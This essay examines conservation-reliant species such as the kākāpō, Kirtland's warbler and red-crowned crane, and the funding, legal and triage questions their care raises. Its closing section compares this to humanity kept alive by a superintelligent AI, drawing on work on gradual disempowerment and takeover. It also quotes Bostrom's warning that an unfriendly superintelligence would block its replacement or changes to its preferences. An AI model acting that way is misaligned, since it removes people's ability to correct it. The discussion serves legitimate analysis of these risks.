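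The department most wants to rid Rakiura (Stewart Island) of introduced predators. All but one of the founders of today's kākāpō population came from this large southern island. Clearing it would do roughly what removing the foxes did for the goose, but Rakiura has a town. It would solve the shortage of space but not infertility, and people would still have to stop predators from returning.

New Zealand has a national goal of eradicating the worst introduced predators by 2050. In its 2025 budget the government closed Predator Free 2050 Ltd, the state company that funded large eradications and research into new methods, and gave its work to the Department of Conservation, which lists the closure among several cuts that together save NZ$5 million a year. Gillies, reporting for the news podcast The Detail, described the government's argument that the change would reduce duplication, and fears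 that without steady funding the country would lose the gains it had made. Those fears have a basis, because any breeding animals left alive can repopulate the area. A half-finished eradication therefore needs trapping for as long as anyone wants to keep the gains.

### Withdrawing the care gradually

Where custodians can't remove the cause, they can still test how much of the care a species needs, as the kākāpō programme is now doing. For the 2026 season, staff planned to check eggs and chicks less often, leave more eggs to hatch in nests, let mothers raise more than one chick and cut the extra food in some areas. They expected more eggs and chicks to die, but accepted this because they could not go on managing every bird individually as the population grew. They will also leave a few of the season's chicks unnamed for the first time in the programme.

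The early results are encouraging. Live Science's *World's fattest parrot — on the verge of extinction 30 years ago* (2026) reported that 105 chicks had hatched from 256 eggs by the beginning of April. That is 41%, compared with 39% in the records Digby and colleagues compiled for 1981 to 2019. About 86% of the 105 chicks reached 150 days, while 80% of the earlier chicks survived long enough to leave the nest. But staff reduced the care only in part, and forecasters had predicted a record rimu crop for 2026, so a poor fruiting year would be a harder test.

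Japan's attempt to wean its cranes off feeding has been rougher. *タンチョウ生息地分散行動計画の進捗状況の評価概要（案）*, the Ministry of the Environment's draft review of its plan to spread the birds out, gives the final aim as a crane population that does not depend on feeding. The ministry began cutting the daily rations in 2015. Many cranes moved to nearby farms and ate the cattle feed instead of dispersing to marshes and rivers. One dairy farmer told Rich and Hida that he had thrown away 300 tons of silage, worth about $85,000, after cranes pecked holes in the covers and it went mouldy. Other towns became wary of hosting the birds.

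Officials said in 2022 that the weaning could take a decade, and it is still going on. *令和７年度タンチョウ保護増殖検討会* (2025), a review meeting agenda from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, includes a policy of reducing the feed at one station, Akan, from the 2025 financial year. But smaller rations don't restore the lost wetlands. If there isn't enough natural food in winter, hungry cranes will look for food on farms, and the farmers will become their custodians against their will.

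### Can care deepen the need for care?

Care might prolong a species' dependence in at least three ways. It can treat a symptom while the cause continues, have side effects that require more care, or let the species adapt to conditions that only people maintain. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The Illinois prairie chicken is the usual example of treating a symptom, because managers brought in birds without restoring the prairie. Mussmann and colleagues estimated that the number of males fell from about 64 in 2010 to 24 in 2013. They also doubt that the new birds restored the population's genetic diversity. Birds in one of the two surviving populations carried more gene variants afterwards, but another standard measure of diversity showed no clear change. The "before" sample was also poor: 32 dead birds of uncertain origin, picked up over 19 years.

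Mussmann and colleagues conclude that importing birds promoted conservation reliance. Their data support the weaker claim that the benefit faded because the habitat was still missing. Without the imports, the population might have died out. The imports would have increased the dependence if, for example, they had led people to put off restoring the prairie, but the researchers did not test that.

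Side effects are better documented, and the kākāpō has had two. The first arose because staff let the birds eat as much as they liked, and well-fed females produced mostly sons. According to Science News' *Dieting to Save a Species*, only 30% of the offspring were female, in a species already short of females. Bruce Robertson, a biologist at the University of Canterbury, warned in a statement carried by Scoop that the imbalance could delay recovery by more than 100 years if uncorrected. He and his colleagues proposed rationing the food, based on a theory of when mothers should favour sons, and genetic tests on the chicks of 2002 indicated that rationing corrected the bias towards sons.

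The second side effect may be harder to undo. Digby and colleagues analysed 225 clutches laid between 1990 and 2019 and found that a clutch was less likely to contain a fertile egg if people had hand-reared the father. Their model gives these chances of at least one fertile egg:

| How the mother mated | Father reared in the wild | Father reared by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 64% | 39% |
| Several times with one male | 72% | 50% |
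| With more than one male | 84% | 66% |

They put the probability that hand-reared fathers lower fertility at 98%, but found no such effect for hand-reared mothers. They attribute the difference to males raised by people learning the wrong sexual behaviour. One male that grew up alone in 1997 became so attached to humans that he apparently could not mate, and staff now raise chicks in groups wherever they can. For most of the males, though, this explanation is a guess. Staff usually hand-rear chicks that are ill or underfed, so poor health early in life could also be responsible.

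If hand-rearing makes males less fertile, it could create a loop in which fewer chicks hatch and staff work harder to rescue each one. That has not happened so far. The kākāpō population has kept rising, and Digby and colleagues think hand-rearing has contributed more to that growth than perhaps any other method. Their finding does support hand-rearing fewer males, which the recent policy of leaving more chicks in their nests may achieve.

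Snake River fall Chinook salmon, in the north-western United States, may be adapting to a dammed river. Until about 1970, nearly all the young fish swam to the sea in their first year. Those that stayed behind probably died, because the river became too warm for them in summer. Most of the fish now pass eight large dams. The reservoirs behind the dams give young salmon somewhere to spend the winter, and releases of cold water from upstream keep one of the reservoirs cool enough in summer. In recent decades, up to 75% of the females returning to breed had waited a year before going to sea. A fish that waits is about 22 centimetres long when it leaves, compared with 11 to 14 for a first-year migrant, and larger fish survive better in the ocean.

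The change in behaviour is well established, but it is unclear whether the fish have evolved or are just responding to a different river. Waples, Elz and colleagues (2017), in *Human-mediated evolution in a threatened species?*, looked for signs of evolution in how fast the young fish grow, since fast growers are thought to leave in their first year. They measured more than 2,600 young salmon at a hatchery and used DNA to match them to their parents.

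Growth ran strongly in families, with an estimated heritability of 0.78, although the researchers think this is too high because siblings also share a mother and an early environment. Faster-growing fish also travelled downstream faster after release, as the theory predicts. Fathers that had left in their first year had faster-growing offspring than fathers that had waited, but there was no such difference between mothers. Waples and colleagues say the results show that the conditions for evolution are present, but do not prove that it has occurred.

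The dams caused this change, so it is not strictly a case of care deepening dependence. But hatcheries are part of the care. They release about five million young fish a year, and one result of the study suggests that they can affect the next generation too. Parents that a hatchery had held back for a full year produced the fastest-growing offspring, an unexpected result that has not yet been explained.

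Whether the salmon have evolved or only adjusted their behaviour matters most if the dams that caused the change are ever removed. Environmental groups, tribes and some state agencies have long wanted to take out four dams on the lower Snake River, which would also drain the reservoirs where the young fish spend the winter. If the salmon have only adjusted their behaviour, they should be able to adjust it back. If they have evolved to wait, many could have nowhere to do so, and the population might lose some or all of the benefit of a free-flowing river. This is conjecture, but Waples and colleagues take it seriously enough to recommend that, if the dams come out, biologists monitor when the young fish migrate as well as how many survive.

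## What happens when management stops, and what keeps custodians to it?

A conservation-reliant species can lose most of its population within a few years if its custodian stops managing it or does too little. It is often hard to show that the lapse caused the decline, because other conditions tend to change at the same time.

The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, had recovered enough by 1996 to come off the state, national and international lists of threatened species. Between 2001 and 2006 its numbers fell by about 75%, and assessors reclassified it as endangered. Lin, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Downlisting and recovery of species assessed by the IUCN*, call this a prime example of what can go wrong when resources move away from a species too soon.

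The woylie's collapse is evidence that the work that saved a species can continue unchanged and no longer be enough. Wildlife officers went on poisoning foxes throughout the decline in the forests of south-western Australia, where most woylies lived, so the collapse is a poor example of what happens when management stops. Biologists still disagree about the cause. The main suspected causes are disease and feral cats, which may have multiplied once there were fewer foxes.

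Conservationists ended their most intensive care of the Mauritius kestrel, captive breeding and release, in the mid-1990s. By then there were hundreds of kestrels, up from only four known wild birds in 1974. Numbers later fell again, and in 2014 the IUCN moved the species from "vulnerable" back to "endangered". But the decline came years after the last releases, on an island that had lost most of its native forest, so it is weak evidence of the effect of ending them.

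Stronger evidence comes from Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, where managers reduced their trapping of cowbirds and measured the result. The trapping protected the black-capped vireo, another songbird whose nests cowbirds lay eggs in. After three years of reduced trapping, the share of vireo nests with cowbird eggs had risen from 7.9% to 23.1%, and too few nests survived to sustain the population. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removing the Kirtland's Warbler From the Federal List* (2019) cites this study and others in which the share of nests with cowbird eggs quickly returned to its old level after trapping ended.

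### How long a species can survive a lapse

Suppose that without care a population shrinks by the same proportion every year. If it starts at N animals and declines at rate r, the time it takes to reach some critical level C is:

t = ln(N/C) ÷ r

The woylie lost 75% of its numbers in five years, or roughly 24% each year (a continuous rate of decline of ln(4) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.28 a year). At that rate, a hypothetical population of 1,000 would fall to 50 in about 11 years.

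A population declining this fast halves every two and a half years, so one starting with 2,000 animals would last only two and a half years longer than one starting with 1,000. Halving the rate of decline would double the time from 11 years to 22.

A species can survive a lapse if the custodian notices the decline, resumes the work and gets results in time. But counts may be years apart, money and staff may take further years to arrive, and some kinds of care work slowly. Restarting a trapping programme can help in the next breeding season, but a newly planted forest has to grow before it helps.

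The formula is only a rough guide, since real populations rarely decline at a constant rate. Small populations can fall faster than it predicts because of inbreeding and chance events. Others level off when the survivors are in places the threat doesn't reach.

### Kirtland's warbler

Managers have cared for Kirtland's warbler in two ways for half a century, and records show what happened when each kind of care began, was reduced or fell short. The bird nests on the ground, almost entirely in northern Michigan, in stands of jack pine about 5 to 23 years old. Wildfire used to create these stands. Fires returned to the jack pine forests of the northern Great Lakes about every 60 years and burned some 85,000 hectares a year. Fire suppression has lengthened the interval to about 775 years and cut the burned area to about 6,300 hectares a year.

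Cowbirds made things worse. They spread into the warbler's range in the late nineteenth century, after settlers had cleared much of the forest. Between 1903 and 1971, observers found cowbird eggs in 48% to 86% of the warbler nests they examined, and the average nest produced less than one young warbler. Surveyors counted 432 singing males, a rough measure of the number of pairs, in 1951 and 201 in 1971.

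Government agencies began trapping cowbirds across the nesting areas in 1972. Over the next decade, cowbirds laid in only about 3% of nests, and the average nest produced 2.8 young. The 1974 count was 167 pairs, while one estimate at the time was that only 42 might have remained without trapping. That would have been a decline of about 40% a year, much faster than the woylie's.

Trapping stopped the decline, but the population then stayed at around 200 males for almost two decades. It began to grow quickly in the 1990s, when much more young forest was available. Some had grown after wildfires, but most soon came from planting. Managers cut mature jack pine, sell the timber to help pay for the work, and plant seedlings in dense thickets with gaps between them, the pattern a fire would leave. By 2015, planted stands made up over 85% of the breeding habitat in use in northern Lower Michigan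 and held over 92% of the warblers there. That year's count was a record 2,383 males.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service delisted the warbler in October 2019 while acknowledging that the species persists only through continual management. The agency relied on a computer model in which the population stayed stable for 50 years if habitat work and cowbird control continued at existing levels. The results also suggested that the warbler could tolerate small, lasting reductions in breeding success.

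The agencies had already begun to test whether they still needed the traps. They closed 12 of the 55 traps in 2015 and another six in 2017. From 2015 through 2017, researchers found cowbird eggs in only 3 of 385 nests in the areas with fewer traps. The agencies suspended all trapping in northern Lower Michigan for the 2018 season, and cowbirds laid in 1 of 129 nests. Cooper, one of the researchers, told All About Birds that the population could safely withstand cowbird eggs in 1% to 2% of nests (*Kirtland's Warbler Delisted After 47 Years of Conservation Work*).

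The result is very different from the one in Texas, probably because cowbirds had become scarcer across the upper Great Lakes. Nobody knows whether they will stay scarce, so the Service included continued monitoring in its plan. Stopping the trapping was a low-risk experiment because researchers were watching the nests and the agencies could set the traps again within a year.

The habitat work has gone less well. The 2021 census found 2,245 pairs, and in *Kirtland’s warbler census shows once-endangered songbird continues to thrive* (2021) the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reported that the birds had flourished since delisting. The next full census, in June 2025, found 1,522 singing males, according to the newsletter of the Kirtland’s Warbler Conservation Team (2025), the partnership of agencies and charities that looks after the species. That is a fall of 32% in four years. In *Kirtland’s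 Warbler Conservation Team addresses decline in songbird’s population* (2025), the Michigan DNR warns that the decline will probably continue for a few years and that the number of pairs could fall below the official goal of 1,000.

The main cause seems to be a shortage of young trees. Large-scale planting began in the 1980s, so most of the management areas now hold trees 30 to 40 years old, too old for the warblers. The original plan assumed that loggers would harvest each stand after 45 to 50 years. But because managers planted the trees densely to suit the birds, the timber isn't worth cutting commercially until it is at least 60 years old. With little to sell, managers have had few chances to clear and replant land over the past decade. A hailstorm worsened the shortage in 2023 by destroying half the jack pine seedlings at a nursery under contract to the state.

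The warbler's delisting in 2019 cannot have caused the habitat shortage. Warblers nest in stands about 6 to 20 years old, so the trees available to them in 2025 started growing between about 2005 and 2019. The species was on the endangered list for nearly all of that time, and listing did not prevent the shortage. Weaker commitment since 2019 could still reduce the habitat available in the 2030s.

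The warbler's recent rate of decline is about 0.10 a year, far slower than the woylie's. If it continued from 1,522, the population would drop below 1,000 in a little over four years, around 2029. Early warning matters because seedlings planted in 2025 won't be useful until about 2031, when the same rate would have brought the population down to about 850. The Michigan DNR says it expected the decline and had been responding for several years, so the actual fall may be smaller.

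The agencies now plan to clear some stands at 20 or 30 years old, selling the wood as mulch or fuel where they can, and leave the 40-year-old trees until they are old enough to sell. They are also using a machine that shreds young trees where they stand, and considering more controlled burning. Even at 850 pairs, the warbler population would be about five times its lowest level.

The Kirtland's warbler also faces risks that Michigan's foresters cannot control. Dry winters in the Bahamas leave the birds in worse condition for migration. Audubon's *Inbreeding Poses Another Challenge to the Rebounding Kirtland’s Warbler* reports that a genetic study led by Anna María Calderón found many potentially damaging variants in the warbler's genome. The delisting decision, however, had concluded that genetic diversity was not a limiting factor.

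### Agreements and endowments

The recovery management agreements that Scott and colleagues proposed in 2005 would be enforceable contracts between the federal wildlife agency and a "conservation manager", usually another federal agency or a state, tribal or local government. A charity could take the role if it had the resources and a good record. Scott and colleagues wanted each agreement to include:

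- biological goals tied to the species' recovery plan;
- specific management actions for the risks the species faces;
- regular evaluation, with revisions where the work is falling short;
- a defined duration;
- assurances that the manager is able to do the work;
- where necessary, permission to harm individual animals incidentally while managing the species before delisting.

They also wanted the agreement to be in operation long before the species left the list, so that the manager's record could be judged. The cost didn't look prohibitive. They cited a 1997 estimate of $32 million to $42 million a year for managing the occupied habitat of species threatened by invasive species or changed fire patterns, which made up about 60% of listed species.

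A fixed term makes an agreement easier to sign, since few governments would promise to pay forever. But the need for management has no end date, so somebody has to renew the agreement repeatedly.

The warbler's arrangements resemble this proposal but are weaker. The Fish and Wildlife Service, the US Forest Service and Michigan's Department of Natural Resources agreed in a memorandum of understanding to keep the population at or above 1,000 pairs whether or not it was listed. They signed it in 2011 and renewed it in 2016 until the end of 2020. An expert reviewer of the delisting proposal pointed out that the memorandum promised management only as funds became available, and that any of the agencies could end it at any time. The Service conceded that its agreements were "not fully legally binding", but replied that they rested on federal and state forestry laws that would remain in force. The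 Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team's *Winter Meeting Agenda* (2026) still listed the memorandum for discussion in February 2026, alongside the breeding plan and the long-term population goal.

The agencies could also lose a third of the birds counted in 2025 and still meet the goal of 1,000 pairs.

An endowment avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a yearly budget. Federal money for endangered species had paid for the cowbird trapping, so delisting would have ended that funding. The Service and Michigan therefore set up an investment fund, which held more than $2.1 million by 2019, and the state agreed to run the trapping. At a 4% annual return, the fund would provide about $84,000 a year. The agreement has no expiry date, but it requires Michigan to consult the Service on its plans only for the first five years after delisting.

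But the money is mainly for controlling cowbirds, which have since become a less pressing problem. Income left over can go to habitat, which otherwise depends on government budgets and the price of jack pine. The custodians had secured funding for the threat whose cost they could estimate, but the shortage turned out to be in money for habitat. A more general endowment would help, and by the time of the delisting the American Bird Conservancy, a charity, had won a grant to start one.

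Agreements can also replace legal protection. Since 2003, federal policy has allowed the Service to leave a species off the list if voluntary conservation work is sufficiently certain to happen and succeed. The New England cottontail, a rabbit that needs dense young shrubland, stayed off the list in 2015 on these grounds. Its partners had funding, measurable goals, a captive breeding programme and a plan to monitor the results. Surveys from 2016 to 2019 suggested the rabbit's distribution had shrunk by a further 50% compared with surveys from 2009 to 2014 (Kovach, Cheeseman and colleagues, 2022, *Separating Proactive Conservation from Species Listing Decisions*).

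The greater sage-grouse, a bird of the western sagebrush, also stayed off the list because of a widely praised partnership. The next administration lifted the bird's habitat protections, and Congress used spending bills to stop the Service from reconsidering whether to list the species. Its numbers have fallen 37% in 20 years.

Both species were already declining when the Service decided not to list them, so these figures don't prove that listing would have saved them. But it is hard to dispute Kovach and colleagues' narrower point that if a voluntary agreement fails, nobody faces a penalty and nothing forces the partners to reconsider. They accept that landowners are more willing to join a cooperative scheme than a punitive one, and would prefer to list the species that need it while keeping that cooperation.

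### Legal duty and lawsuits

The Endangered Species Act can forbid a logging company to destroy a nest, but it seldom requires anyone to plant a forest. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service notes that Michigan had no legal obligation under the Act to manage habitat for the warbler in the 40 years before delisting. The state voluntarily replanted more than 20,000 hectares for the bird over three decades, though forestry laws and timber sales gave it other reasons to plant trees. The warbler's case suggests that a species that needs active management can do well on voluntary help for a long time, and that delisting may change less than people fear.

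For species that mainly need people not to harm them, changes in the law matter more. The narrower definition of "harm" that the US government adopted in July 2026 lets developers alter important habitat as long as they don't immediately kill or injure the animals. A week later, the Interior Department ended the automatic protection of threatened species, which dated from 1975 for animals and 1977 for plants. Officials will instead write a plan for each newly listed species, which could take a long time, and companies can ask for exemptions in the meantime. Another new rule requires officials to consider economic costs when they decide which habitat is critical.

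About 30 species, including the monarch butterfly, were then waiting for a decision on whether to list them as threatened. Noah Greenwald of the Center for Biological Diversity argued that exempting the industries that destroy habitat would often exempt the main threat to a species, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News republished.

The government's main reason was economic. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that people had used the Act to block almost any new project, which raised costs for families and weakened national security. He also argued that success should be measured by how many species recover and leave the list. Supporters added that landowners had gained nothing by helping a species improve from endangered to threatened, because the old rule kept the same restrictions in place. Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center says the new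 approach lets officials reward progress.

The argument about incentives has some force, since much of the care that species need takes place on land whose owners could refuse it. But it supports relaxing restrictions in return for actual recovery more strongly than it supports withholding automatic protection from a species that is newly listed and still declining.

Such rules can also change back, as they did when the Biden administration reversed similar changes made by the first Trump administration. A slowly declining species might come through a four-year gap in protection without much damage, but a population declining at the woylie's rate would lose two-thirds of its animals in that time.

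Lawsuits are one way to hold a government to its duties between elections, as the case of Yellowstone's grizzly bears showed. But opponents of stricter protection can sue too, as Wood's organisation and the Rocky Mountain Elk Foundation did in 2024 over the Biden administration's decision to restore automatic protection. A government can also remove the duty that a lawsuit would enforce. In March 2026 the Trump administration exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the Act, after Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the country was at war with Iran.

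The species have no part in making or enforcing these arrangements. All three signatories of the memorandum are custodians, and they can change its terms by agreeing among themselves. The warbler cannot draw on the endowment or bring a case, so its interests count only to the extent that people take them up. This makes it important which species people care about.

### Public affection

Good news can weaken people's sense of obligation. Most arguments over "downlisting", the IUCN's term for moving a species to a lower category of risk, come from this fear. Downlisting is rare. Lin and colleagues found that of 163,040 species on the Red List, 222 moved to a lower category between 2007 and 2024 because they had really improved, while nearly six times as many got worse. To avoid reacting to a brief upturn, the IUCN downlists a species only after it has gone five years without meeting the criteria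 for the higher category.

Lin and colleagues compared four well-known Asian animals whose downlisting was either complete or under discussion:

| Species | Change in category | What followed or what critics feared |
|---|---|---|
| Giant panda | Endangered to vulnerable, 2016 | Critics feared cuts in funding, but China kept the panda in its highest class of legal protection |
| Red-crowned crane | Endangered to vulnerable, 2021 | Growth in Japan's fed population hid a fall of over 90% in China |
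| Saiga antelope | Critically endangered to near threatened, 2023 | Little controversy, although the saiga still depends on conservation |
| Black-faced spoonbill | Endangered to least concern, proposed in 2024 | Critics feared losing the status that had helped to win protected areas and stop military activity at breeding sites |

They attribute the saiga's smooth reassessment to early consultation. Local experts and donors took part and knew what result to expect. This may explain why there was less argument, but it doesn't show that the saiga's care is more secure than the panda's.

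A change in Red List category may affect the care a species receives. Some countries, including China and South Korea, refer to the list when they decide what to protect, although the IUCN advises against using it that way. Some donors also favour the most threatened species. The Mohamed bin Zayed Species Conservation Fund, for example, gives priority to endangered and critically endangered species, so an animal that improves to "vulnerable" loses that priority.

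It is unclear whether downlisting reduces funding, because hardly anyone has compared a species' budget before and after. Broader evidence on whether more threatened species receive more money is mixed. In Australia between 1993 and 2000, most of the money for threatened birds went to those closest to extinction. But the European Union's main conservation programme gave a disproportionate share of its money to species of least concern between 1992 and 2013. In a review of more than 14,600 projects worldwide, species outside the threatened categories made up less than a quarter of those covered but received more than a third of the funding.

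Public appeal is one likely reason. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a species' charisma can matter more to donors than its risk of extinction. If so, a popular animal such as the panda will probably keep its funding whatever its threat category. An obscure species may have little besides its threatened status to attract money, so if it recovers and loses that status, it could also lose the care that made its recovery possible.

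### Triage

A custodian may also choose to stop caring for a species because the same money could save more species elsewhere. Conservationists call this triage, after the practice of sorting patients in an emergency. It particularly threatens conservation-reliant species because their care costs money indefinitely.

The case for triage rests on how unevenly governments spend. *Conservation Hospice* (2020), an essay that opposes triage, describes a study by Gerber of US spending on endangered species, which found that some species kept declining despite receiving far more than their recovery plans called for. Gerber calculated that the excess spent on 50 of these species would fully fund the plans of more than 180 others. If these figures are right, refusing to choose between species also does harm, because some that could have recovered go without help.

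The essay objects that the calculation treats the total budget as fixed, when governments could increase it many times over if they wanted to. Talk of triage may also make an inadequate budget seem acceptable, and money taken from a hopeless case may not go to an easier one. Triage disadvantages animals that naturally live at low densities, because they cost more to protect. Difficult cases also sometimes produce methods that later save other species.

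These are good reasons to doubt that abandoning a species will bring the promised benefits. But as long as the budget is limited, money spent on one species can't be spent on another, and Gerber's figures suggest that some current spending achieves very little.

The essay's alternative is to treat species with poor prospects as a hospice treats dying patients, giving each one some care. This would ease the decline, protect the surrounding ecosystem and leave time for a new remedy. It would also commit custodians to looking after species that may never recover, so it depends heavily on public support. The essay predicts that people will demand money for tigers and polar bears until the last one is gone. That may be right, but more than half of the species on the US list are plants and lichens, which may not attract the same support.

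## How well does the comparison fit a humanity kept alive by an AI?

The idea that people might live at the discretion of machines is much older than the biologists' term. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot in California. In it, Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at MIT, warned that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back. "We would survive at their sufferance," he said, and with luck the machines "might decide to keep us as pets".

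Minsky was talking about a computer that ran a country's economy or nuclear defences and came to rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. He said that switching off such a system would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Darrach added that American power grids, telephones and food distribution already relied so heavily on computers that disconnecting them would risk a complete breakdown. The article therefore described people as needing the machines both to refrain from harming them and to keep providing services they could no longer manage without.

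Minsky's remark is better read as an image than as a forecast. He also told *Life* that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Horgan (2026) recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that a former associate of Minsky once advised a journalist not to use Minsky's outrageous statements unless he had made them three times.

### From pets to protected wildlife

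Later writers have continued to compare people to pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Minsky's remark to argue that even a kind owner's pets are not free. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a tolerable future in which people live like housecats among far more powerful creatures, but fears that people are more likely to go extinct like the dodo. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses the full range of ways humans treat animals, including on farms and in laboratories, as a model of how a superintelligence might treat weaker minds.

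The physicist Max Tegmark included a "zookeeper" AI among the scenarios in a 2017 book. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) lists Tegmark's scenarios and argues that if even selfish humanity can set aside vast tracts of land for wildlife, a superintelligence probably wouldn't kill people for their resources.

People keep pets for company and cattle for meat, but they protect an obscure songbird mostly because they want it to exist. Of the three, protected wildlife is therefore the closest match for a humanity kept alive by a superintelligence that needs nothing from it.

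Writers on AI have compared people to protected wildlife but apparently have not called them "conservation-reliant". The closest example is *The Quiet Extinction*, an anonymous thought experiment set in 2040. Its superintelligence is not hostile to people, but humanity disappears because the AI fails to "actively preserve the conditions" in which people remain parents, builders and a self-renewing species. Nobody seems to have matched the parts of the comparison one by one, so the right-hand column of this table extends the biologists' ideas beyond what they proposed.

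| Part | Kirtland's warbler | Humanity under a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent | A bird population | People, as individuals and as a species |
| Custodian | Government agencies and charities | One AI, or many |
| Lasting threat | Cowbirds, and forest that no longer burns | Loss of land, energy and food to other uses, or attack by AIs |
| Yearly care | Trapping and planting | Leaving people enough resources, or supplying and defending them |
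| Lapse | Too little young forest | The AI gives people less, or stops |

The comparison is weakest on the source of the threat. Cowbirds exist independently of the agencies that trap them, but much of the danger to people in these futures would come from the custodian itself or from other AIs like it.

### How people could become reliant

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could end up in this position without losing a war with machines, and without any AI planning to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people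 overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

A firm that replaces its workers with cheaper and faster AI outcompetes one that does not. Workers lose their wages and can no longer spend the money that made it profitable to produce what they want. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills that AI is about to overtake, which would leave fewer people able to take the work back.

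A government that lives on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as some oil-funded governments already show. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, but they would not need them if AI ran the security forces. Culture also loses a safeguard, because ideologies that destroy their followers have tended to die with them, and AIs could keep spreading such ideologies.

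Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state shared out the profits from AI, citizens who used to fund the state would instead depend on its payments. The state would gain economic power over them just as it stopped needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable, and perhaps grow richer, while they control an ever smaller part of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at the far end of this process to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

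The young forest that the warbler needs used to be a by-product of wildfire, and now somebody has to create it on purpose. Most people's food is likewise a by-product of an economy that depends on their work. If the economy stopped depending on it, somebody would have to feed them on purpose, year after year, which is very close to what biologists mean by conservation reliance.

### The argument from a small share

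*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, reaches permanent disempowerment by a different argument, which starts from why animals fare badly among people. Wild species come under pressure when preserving them takes a lot of resources, and farm animals suffer because people extract something from them. A mature superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would have no reason to farm them. It would also be so far ahead of them that it could keep them alive and well with a trivial share of its resources, so slight concern for them would be enough. The essay compares this concern to what people would feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could save safely and with almost no effort, and suggests that AIs trained on human writing might acquire that much.

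But an AI that cared only slightly about people would not give them a large share of resources. The essay argues that matter stays scarce in the long run and that the superintelligence would have its own uses for it, so people would get a tiny part of what they might otherwise have claimed across some four billion reachable galaxies. In the discussion below the essay, the author gives a 20% probability to extinction, 2% to humanity getting a significant share of the universe, and 1% to a future seriously at odds with human wishes, which leaves about 77% for comfortable but permanent disempowerment. These are one person's guesses, and the author accepts that the argument fails unless the AI cares about people at least a little.

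One commenter calls this a fragile equilibrium, because an AI that cared slightly less would let humanity go extinct and one that cared slightly more would share power. The range in between may be wider than that, since keeping people alive would take few resources, far fewer than giving them an equal share. A stronger objection is that an AI might not keep people alive even if it could do so easily. People have left thousands of threatened animal species without any documented help, although governments could afford far more conservation than they pay for.

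Biologists would measure the loss differently than the essay does. A Green Score measures a species against the range it once occupied, so humanity's score would not fall if it kept the whole Earth but lost the galaxies. The essay also counts the loss of what people could have become, which biologists don't measure when they assess a songbird.

### Grades of human dependence

Scott and colleagues arranged species on a continuum from captivity to independence, and possible human futures can be placed on a similar one. Carroll and colleagues considered how a species would fare if people vanished. The same test can be applied here by considering how humanity would fare if the AI vanished.

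| What people need from the AI | If the AI vanished | Nearest species |
|---|---|---|
| To be left alone with their land, farms and power stations | They would carry on, perhaps better off | Gray wolf |
| Defence against other AIs, or against weapons and diseases they cannot counter | They would be exposed to whatever danger remained | Black-footed ferret |
| Food, power and medicine from systems they cannot run | Many might die before the rest relearned how | Red-crowned crane |
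| Management of births and upbringing | Their numbers would dwindle | Kākāpō |
| Storage as data, or life as software on the AI's machines | They would end at once, or never return | Guam kingfisher when it lived only in zoos |

Only the first of these grades is pure restraint. Relative disempowerment probably starts there, because people would still have the skills and equipment to look after themselves. As people lost those, it would move towards the third grade, perhaps without anyone noticing while supplies kept coming. Absolute disempowerment also belongs in the third grade, but it corresponds to a lapse because the supplies have begun to fail.

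Tegmark's scenarios are harder to place because they describe how people would live more than what they would need. Van Belle rates life under a "protector god" as very good and life under a zookeeper as very bad. The protector god may help people invisibly in heaven-like surroundings, while the zookeeper keeps some people alive and cares for them to an extent. Zoos control breeding, so the zookeeper scenario implies the fourth grade. But the protector god scenario could also imply the third or fourth if people had come to rely on help they didn't know they were getting, just as a species' Red List category may not show that it depends on conservation.

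The details of permanent disempowerment suggest a grade much further down the table than the first, in which humanity would live on a reserve that the AI leaves alone. The essay places humanity inside "superintelligent governance" in any case. In the discussion, its author suggests that digitising people might take the fewest resources of any way to preserve them, and that they might be made harmless by having no direct access to the physical world. This version of the argument is the most comfortable, but it may also involve the most complete dependence. If care lapsed, people living as software would stop when the machines did, whereas even a population declining as fast as the woylie's would leave its custodian some years to return.

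### What people have that wildlife lacks

People are building their possible custodian and can try to shape what it cares about, whereas warblers had no part in designing the US Forest Service. People may also be able to delay building it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity could postpone superintelligence for a thousand years and lose very little. It estimates the loss at roughly one galaxy every few years, or a few hundred of the four billion reachable galaxies over a thousand years. People alive today would lose far more, since they might miss cures and longer lives, and the essay gives that loss little weight.

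This is the biggest difference in people's favour, but it may not last. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour rather than writing its goals directly, so it can end up with goals they did not want. Kulveit and colleagues add that even if each system behaved well, competition among firms and states could still push people aside. A mistake might also be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

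People also know what may be coming, which no animal does. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the account of gradual disempowerment for leaving this out. He argues that the feedback loops in that account all reinforce the decline, as if societies would slide towards catastrophe without organising against it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and sometimes reverse a trend.

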